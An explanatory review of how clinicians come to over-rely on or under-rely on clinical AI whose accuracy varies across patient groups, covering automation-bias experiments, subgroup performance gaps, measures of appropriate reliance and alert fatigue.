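# Calibrating Clinicians' Reliance on AI That Is Reliable in Some Cases and Not in Others

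## What is calibrated reliance, and why is it hard when AI competence is uneven?

Calibrated reliance means acting on an AI's output when doing so improves the decision, and not otherwise. It matters in medicine because many clinical AI systems have uneven competence, meaning that their accuracy varies so much between kinds of case that the average is misleading for many of them. A system may be right for most patients but often wrong for older people, people with a rare disease, or people whose scans came from an unfamiliar machine. A clinician who always follows the system accepts its mistakes in those patients, while one who always ignores it loses a lot of correct advice about the rest.

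### What the tools do, and who decides

Clinical AI comes in a few forms. Alert systems monitor electronic records and interrupt a nurse or doctor when a patient's numbers look worrying. Image-reading software flags a suspicious patch on a mammogram or moves an urgent head scan to the front of the queue. Risk scores estimate the chance of a future event, such as a 12% chance of readmission within a month. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, give prose answers to questions about what to test for or prescribe.

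Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, including 331 that year. Radiology devices made up more than three quarters of the authorisations from 2023 onwards. An authorised device may go unused, and doctors also adopt tools on their own. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, report that 66% of American physicians use language models.

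A person nearly always makes the final decision. Wu and colleagues point out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though the models cannot reliably indicate the limits of their knowledge. Physicians therefore have to tell good output from bad themselves.

Sensitivity and specificity are two common measures of a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women and followed the women's records for 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because they include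 cancers that surfaced only in the years after the scan. For cancers found at the screening visit, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first reader.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. The AI flagged about 65 women in every 1,000, and roughly 9 of those had or developed cancer, so its PPV was about 14%. PPV falls as a disease gets rarer, so even a good test for a rare condition produces mostly false alarms. The fourth measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; the mammography system reached 0.978 on the cancers from the screening visit. All these figures are averages over the particular patients tested.

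### Reliance, trust and probability calibration

Reliance is behaviour: the clinician acts on the AI's output. It can fail in two ways.

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Trust is an attitude, and it is a poor guide to whether people rely on a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust from reliance because someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, or rate it highly just because it tends to agree with them. Agreement also makes reliance hard to measure, since a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis unaided is counted as showing "correct reliance" even though the AI changed nothing. Most of the experiments address this by asking for a decision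 before the advice and another after it.

Calibrated reliance is different from probability calibration, which is a property of the model. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. A model can rank patients perfectly and still state every risk at double its true value. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that such miscalibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment. But even when a model is well calibrated, a clinician can still follow it in the wrong cases.

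The four-cell table also has a weakness, because clinicians at the bedside don't know which row they are in. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object on roughly these grounds to defining good reliance as "follow when right, reject when wrong". They separate how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree from whether the person picks the right disagreements. A doctor could side with the AI in the ideal share of disagreements but pick the wrong ones. The definition of calibrated reliance at the start of this section therefore has to refer to what a clinician could know when deciding. A clinician who relies on the AI sensibly will still sometimes land in the over-reliance cell through bad luck.

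### Where uneven competence comes from

A single model can be much more accurate on some groups of images than on others. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. It was right on 87% of test images, with 91% accuracy for patients up to 60 and 84% for older patients. They then used an algorithm to group the images by the model's predictions and by features that a second, non-medical model extracted. Across the resulting 15 groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%. Some of that spread reflects how common the condition was in each group, but AUROC also varied, from 0.67 to 0.89. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged, so it detected 98% of the true cases but correctly identified only 2% of the healthy hearts.

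The most obvious cause of such gaps is too little training data. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammography collection in which 71.3% of studies came from Hologic machines, 21.4% from Siemens and 7.3% from GE. A model trained on it gets about ten Hologic examples for every GE one.

Equipment also changes after an AI is trained. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected settings from 498 British machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some clinics used image processing that no other site did. The audit cites a case in which a software upgrade changed image sharpness so slightly that people could hardly see it, after which an AI began recalling about four times as many women. Training sets tend to lag behind such changes because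 developers can label a mammogram normal only after the woman's next screening.

Then there are shortcuts. A model can pick up on something that accompanies a disease in the training images without being part of the disease. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, for instance, so a model could score well by detecting drains and then miss the patients whom nobody has treated yet. Bissoto and colleagues list earlier work in which the accuracy of chest X-ray models depended on drains, on the letters that mark left and right, and on the direction of the beam. In their own data, pacemakers were a defining feature of one weak group. (Only 200 of the test images had pacemaker labels, so that is a lead more than a finding.)

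Case mix also matters, because a hospital's patients may differ from the ones the developers had. The models in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) did 5% worse on outpatient scans than on inpatient ones. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold on images from 2016, then ran it silently at two London services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, so they had to reset the threshold. A cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* was therefore right to want proof that an AI "works safely in our patients and in our hospital".

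Finally, the AI may lack information that the doctor has, such as what the patient says in conversation (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*). If a man mentions that he stopped his tablets last week and nobody records it, a model working from his record will misjudge him and other patients like him.

The groups on which an AI performs poorly do not always match categories that a clinician would think to check. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparities by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, yet the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% on an older one. In the heart study, two groups had drains, tubes or similar devices in the images and looked alike on every recorded attribute that stood out, but the model's sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. Clinicians cannot use a rule of thumb for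 a group that nobody can describe. Results are often unreported even for groups that can be described. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 19% of FDA-approved AI devices come with results by age group.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of common cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 55% of the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%. A clinician working alone is right in 80% of both kinds of case. Suppose also that everyone can tell the two kinds apart.

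| Policy | Common cases | Weak cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always follow the AI | 95% | 55% | 91% |
| Follow it in a random half of cases | 87.5% | 67.5% | 85.5% |
| Follow it only in the common cases | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

Following the AI half the time as a compromise is worse than always following it. Donahue and colleagues prove more generally that a person who gives the AI the same weight in every kind of case can never do better than both the AI and the unaided human, because the result is a weighted average of the two. Moderate scepticism therefore helps only if clinicians apply it to the right patients.

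The policy that targets the right patients is only 2.5 points more accurate overall than always following the AI. A hospital could miss a gain that small in its audit or decide it isn't worth the trouble. But the whole gain comes from the weak group, which is 100 out of 1,000 patients. In that group, accuracy rises by 25 points, as the number of patients who get a wrong answer drops from 45 to 20. The overall gain is a tenth as large because it averages over all 1,000 patients.

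The example also shows why calibrated reliance is hard for clinicians. The AI makes 45 mistakes in the 100 weak cases and another 45 in the 900 common ones, so a clinician who remembers only its errors would recall as many from each group. To see the difference, the clinician would have to compare error rates. Even a clinician who spots every weak case can lose the benefit by also setting the AI aside in a fifth of the common ones, where the AI is more accurate. Overall accuracy is then 90.8%, slightly below the 91% from always following the AI, because common cases outnumber weak ones nine to one.

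People who use a system that is right nine times in ten get little practice at catching its errors. Wu and colleagues note that high accuracy can raise the risk of undetected errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that clinicians often could not distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

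The clinician's flat 80% accuracy is a simplification, since patients who are hard for the AI are often hard for doctors too. Donahue and colleagues show that the approach can still help when both do worse in the same cases. The clinician only has to be more accurate than the AI in those cases. If the clinician's accuracy in the weak group were also 55%, overruling the AI would gain nothing.

### Two standards for success

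One standard, which researchers call complementarity, requires the clinician and AI together to perform better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as the team's error, L_HAI, being smaller than both the human's error alone, L_H, and the AI's error alone, L_AI. The paper also argues that the concept has unsolved theoretical problems.

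Human-AI teams usually fall short of calibrated reliance. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, the teams in their analysis did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23. Teams tended to gain when the human was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in medicine when they gave 101 physicians real consultation cases, some with a chatbot and some without. The physicians did better with AI access but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that the chatbot had made.

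The other standard is that a clinician should never do worse with the AI than without it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) formalize this by defining harm as a case in which a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system's help. They found a trade-off between avoiding such harm and raising average accuracy.

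Applied patient by patient, that standard would rule out almost any useful tool. The best policy in the worked example is to follow the AI in the common cases. If the clinician's mistakes and the AI's are independent, this policy corrects the clinician's wrong answer for 171 patients in 1,000 but gives a wrong answer to 36 whom the clinician would have got right. It is more reasonable to apply the standard to kinds of case. It would then still rule out always following the AI, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 91% but lowers accuracy in the weak group from 80% to 55%.

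A team can be more accurate on average than either the human or the AI alone and still do worse than the unaided human in some kinds of cases. Donahue and colleagues construct a scenario in which doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. Together they are off by only 0.45, which is complementarity. But in half of the cases, using the algorithm raises the doctors' average error from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues also prove that if the team's error in each kind of case lies between the human's and the AI's, a team that achieves complementarity cannot improve on the unaided human in every kind of case. In the worked example, the group that doesn't improve is the weak group, which stays at 80%, and that is about the best one can expect for it.

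### Is reliance the right thing to study?

Some researchers think this framing neglects what clinicians need. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) groups the usual measures under the acronym TRAP: trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task. The worked example above is open to this criticism because its clinician simply accepts or rejects each answer.

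Sivaraman and colleagues argue that clinicians often follow only part of a recommendation. Experiments also tend to present the AI's output at a convenient point in the decision, whereas on a ward it may arrive after the doctor has entered the order. The AI's task is usually only part of what the clinician is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis may prompt an extra test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient, but an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would record this as over-reliance. Clinicians also find uses that nobody designed for, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues. Sivaraman and colleagues do not want to abandon trust and reliance measures entirely, but they would rather have researchers choose the behaviour that matters and build the most realistic setting they can around it, for example by having radiologists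 write a report as they normally would.

This criticism of the evidence is hard to dispute. Of the 45 clinician studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, two took place in real clinics and one looked at change over time. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were novices at the task. The criticism is weaker when applied to the concept of calibrated reliance. When the AI and the clinician answer the same question, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, following a wrong answer means a missed cancer or a needless recall, even if the software is useful in other ways.

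The objection is strongest for language models. Their advice is a list of possible actions, and a physician may sensibly accept some and reject others. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in such advice were omissions, and a physician cannot reject a recommendation that the model never made. Wu and colleagues scored each action separately, which captures partial reliance that a single accept-or-reject measure would miss.

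## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

Clinicians often follow wrong AI advice and often reject right advice, but the rates vary widely between experiments. In a mammography study, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a dermatology study, doctors whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. These doctors seemed less willing to follow advice than the radiologists, probably in part because they had already committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

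### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

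| Radiologists | Correct rating when the AI was right | Correct rating when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The two columns cover different images, and without an unaided reading of the same images we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. But the difference in images alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 37 to 60 points. The radiologists also rejected right advice. When the AI's suggestion was correct (middle column), every group still gave a different rating nearly one time in five.

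In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had marked harmless anatomy as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

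*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the experiment closest to the problem of uneven competence, because its AI was wrong about a recognisable kind of patient. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased version rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more but made normal predictions for the other two diagnoses, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the site Syfrah.

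The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, about four times the size of the gain.

Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. In principle, a heatmap should reveal when a model relies on an irrelevant feature. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news report by Malcom and Smith, describes heatmaps that pointed to low bone density, a sign of old age and not of pneumonia. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw the heatmaps. This was 2.3 points better than without heatmaps, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so heatmaps may help a little but clearly don't restore the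 lost accuracy.

Physicians who have studied AI's weaknesses also follow its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

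Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It also had no group working without AI. (In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a follow-up with 72 physicians, cues about the advice's likely accuracy improved scores.)

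In a pilot experiment from October 2026, clinicians often accepted wrong AI recommendations even though they trusted them less than right ones. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short cases, each with a recommendation to accept or reject. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the right ones, although they learned after every case whether they had chosen correctly. Their trust in the wrong recommendations was lower by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. The participants came from a paid online panel and nobody verified their credentials, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the gap between the clinicians' reported trust and their decisions.

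An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but misses of this kind are worrying because nothing on the screen gives the reader a reason to look again.

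Clinicians make these errors with human advice too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when it was labeled as a human expert's as when it was labeled as an AI's.

### Rejecting right advice

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, record the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used an earlier version of this scheme with 223 dermatologists, who each judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Their counts look like this:

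| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right throughout | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Doctor abandons a shared right answer | 6 |
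| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong throughout | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Doctor abandons a shared wrong answer | 3 |

The simulated AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew its overall accuracy. They would have scored 79% by copying all its answers, but they scored 64% alone and 65% with its help. They switched answers in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were initially wrong and the AI was right. They kept their first answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where it was right and the AI's was wrong.

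In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14% of the cases where the AI could mislead them, and a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it could correct them. Excessive caution could explain why both rates are low, but not why wrong advice changed answers more often than correct advice. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100, and the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a correct answer could become a wrong one just by drifting towards the centre. Measured by how far the slider moved towards the AI's position, correct advice had slightly more influence than wrong advice.

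Cabitza and colleagues condense the eight patterns into a single score, which they call appropriate reliance:

AR = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

The digits stand for the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. N011, for example, is the number of cases in which the doctor was wrong at first, the AI was right and the doctor switched to the right answer. The arrows mean that cases with three right answers count only if the doctor became more confident after seeing the AI's answer, and cases with three wrong answers count only if the doctor became less confident. N is the total number of cases.

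The paper reports this score for six experiments with over 300 professionals, who read knee MRIs, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy recordings. The pooled score was 28%, and scores ranged from 17% for the heart tracings to 39% for the spinal X-rays. On the paper's scale, a score below 30% is poor.

The 28% score understates how often doctors handled cases well, because it gives no credit when a doctor is right and already certain, and so can't become more certain when the AI agrees. Based on the reported counts, the same diagnoses would score 12% if the dermatologists' confidence never shifted in the required direction and 75% if it always did.

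The paper's simpler counts are more informative. The professionals changed their first answer 28% of the time when the AI contradicted it. When the advice was correct, their odds of sticking to a wrong answer were about twice their odds of switching. They mostly kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. The exception was the spinal X-ray experiment, where seven orthopaedic specialists switched in 44% of disagreements. Accuracy still rose on average, by 2 points according to the paper's abstract and 3.5 according to its results.

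Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own information. The AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but extra information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow looks like pneumonia to both the radiologist and the AI, for example, the radiologist counts two pieces of evidence when there is little more than one. So radiologists may change their assessment too little when the AI disagrees with them and become too confident when it agrees.

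The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same findings. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found similar underweighting in a separate experiment in which the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a human or an AI alone, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

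In an older trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to the language model GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial didn't measure which.

### Why the results conflict

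The dermatologists and the professionals in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments all answered before they saw the advice, while the mammography readers gave a single rating while seeing the AI's suggestion. Someone who has already answered has examined the case and has an answer to defend, but someone who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for signs that it is right. This would explain why the answer-first experiments mostly show stubbornness. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and doctors differed.

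How obvious the error is also affects whether clinicians follow wrong advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen showing AI advice on drug doses for sepsis. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% counting the doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

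That is much better than the mammography result, but the unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high. The researchers had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised bad doses on sight, which would not help them catch a plausible-looking mistake.

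### Why clinicians differ from one another

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI changed the performance of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. According to Axis Imaging News, the analysis covered 324 patient cases, and AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Radiologists who performed poorly on their own did not benefit consistently either, so giving the software to a hospital's weakest readers would not necessarily produce the largest improvement.

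The study was not designed to explain these differences. One likely reason is that two radiologists with the same overall accuracy can miss different things. An AI that is good at spotting collapsed lungs helps a radiologist who overlooks them much more than one who doesn't. Years in practice poorly predict where a doctor's mistakes overlap with the AI's.

Doctors also differ in their general willingness to follow advice. The dermatologists who trusted the system more relied on it more, but trust explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance. Trust made them more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, so it did not make them better at choosing when to rely on the AI. An affinity for technology and an enjoyment of demanding thinking had no detectable effect.

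Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The benefit of resisting wrong advice and the harm of rejecting right advice roughly cancelled out. Dermatologists with up to five years of experience gained 0.7 points from the AI and those with more experience gained 1.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

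In other experiments experience gives some protection, presumably because experts have a firmer view of the case and can disagree with the AI. Very experienced readers ignored all of the AI's false aneurysm findings, and in the mammography study they were right more than twice as often as beginners when the AI was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that 11 of the 27 radiologists in that study counted as inexperienced, with an average of five months' practice in reading mammograms. But the experts' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the AI was wrong. Experience can't help much when the expert is also unsure, and those are the cases in which a wrong suggestion is most likely to mislead.

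Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report the starkest contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When their software wrongly suggested or ruled out autism, none of the trainees reached the right diagnosis, compared with 67% of the fully trained clinicians. However, each trainee saw at most one wrong suggestion, so the trainees' result is based on about a dozen decisions at most.

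Junior doctors can also make up for inexperience by asking for help. In the intensive-care simulation, they asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses than seniors, but when requests for help are also counted, juniors dealt with 94% of the unsafe doses and seniors with 91%. Neither difference in handling unsafe doses was statistically significant. A junior doctor alone on a night shift might not be able to get a second opinion.

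### From the experiment to the clinic

In almost all of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Errors made up 21% of the advice to the dermatologists, 30% in the main mammography set, and half or more in the trials by Qazi and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues. We can learn from these experiments how people respond to an error, but not how much harm the errors do overall.

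The mammography figures show how much the AI's error rate matters. If inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time after correct suggestions and 19.8% after wrong ones, whatever the error rate, they would be right 76.7% of the time overall with an AI that was wrong on 5% of images. That is only three points lower than with a perfect AI. But in a group of patients for whom the AI was wrong 45% of the time, as in the weak cases of the previous section's worked example, they would be right only 52.7% of the time. Very experienced radiologists would be right 65.7% of the time in the same group.

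It is doubtful that clinicians would follow wrong advice at the same rate when errors are rarer. A radiologist who sees an error in every third image has much more reason to stay alert than one who sees an error once a week. If rarer errors make clinicians less alert, they would follow a larger share of the wrong advice in practice than in the experiments, even though they would receive less of it.

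Küper and colleagues also placed the errors artificially, choosing at random which lesions the AI would get wrong, regardless of difficulty. A real AI's errors cluster, and some of the clusters will consist of cases that doctors find hard too, where they are less likely to catch the mistake. The biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues are more realistic in this respect, which is a good reason to take it more seriously than its modest effect sizes might suggest.

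No patient could be harmed in any of these experiments, and doctors may check the AI's advice more carefully when someone's life depends on it. They may also check it less, because they are busier on a ward than when answering an online survey, and even the intensive-care simulation put no time pressure on the doctors. It's hard to say which effect would be larger.

Results from studies that plant errors in the advice don't go out of date when a new model comes out, because the researchers wrote or altered the advice themselves. But as models improve, the AI will be right in a growing share of its disagreements with doctors, so under-reliance will do more harm on average. Over-reliance will still be the bigger danger in groups of patients where the AI remains weak.

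There is little evidence from routine care. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after a hospital system began using AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with the AI far less often after deployment, though some continued to disagree with it much more than others. The drop could mean that they had learned from a good tool or that they had stopped questioning its results.

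Even follow-up scans don't clearly show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. This could mean either that the first diagnosis was wrong or that the treatment had worked.

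## Why do clinicians stop responding to alerts?

Clinicians stop responding to alerts mainly because most of the alerts they receive aren't worth acting on. This decline in response after many false, repeated or useless alerts is called alert fatigue, and it is partly a form of learning. A nurse who finds nothing wrong after nine alerts out of ten has learned that most of the system's alerts are false. But if she judges every alert by that overall record, she will also dismiss alerts about the kinds of patient for whom the system is usually right.

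### Why most alerts for rare conditions are false

Suppose 3% of a hospital's 10,000 patients are developing a dangerous condition, and an alert system detects it with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Does not have it | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

The PPV is 180 / 1,150, or about 16%. False alerts outnumber true ones because 10% of the many patients without the condition is more than 60% of the few who have it. If 30% of patients had the condition, the same system would produce 1,800 true alerts and 700 false ones, a PPV of 72%.

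Detecting all 300 cases would raise the PPV to only 24%, because there would still be 970 false alerts. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alerts to 97 and raise the PPV to 65%.

### Responding to alarms and relaxing in silence

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two responses to an alarm system. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. (Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly, to cover both.) In theory, compliance depends on the PPV, and reliance in this narrow sense depends on how often silence is correct.

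In the example, 8,730 of the 8,850 patients with no alert, or 98.6%, do not have the condition. A clinician could therefore learn to ignore the alerts and to relax when there are none. But that percentage is high mostly because the condition is rare, and the system still misses 120 of the 300 patients who have it.

In laboratory experiments, people often respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, and the rest responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

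Matching, which means responding to the same percentage of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is correct 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is correct only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Later experiments found less matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When the students could not check an alarm, their average response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were true, but 35 of the 56 students responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

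When Manzey and colleagues let other students check each alarm against the plant's data, they left far fewer alarms unanswered. Checking was the most common response even when 90% of alarms were false, and doubling the time a check took made little difference. But when students had to do a third task at the same time, those with the least reliable alarms again ignored most of them. Clinicians can usually check an alert by looking at the patient or the chart, so this result suggests that false alerts do the most damage when staff are too busy to check.

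### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on with the original order. Override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), which warns that overriding can become a habit and lead clinicians to miss true alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings. An older review found override rates of 49% to 96% across studies.

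More targeted alerts can have lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of the 2,361 alerts (37%).

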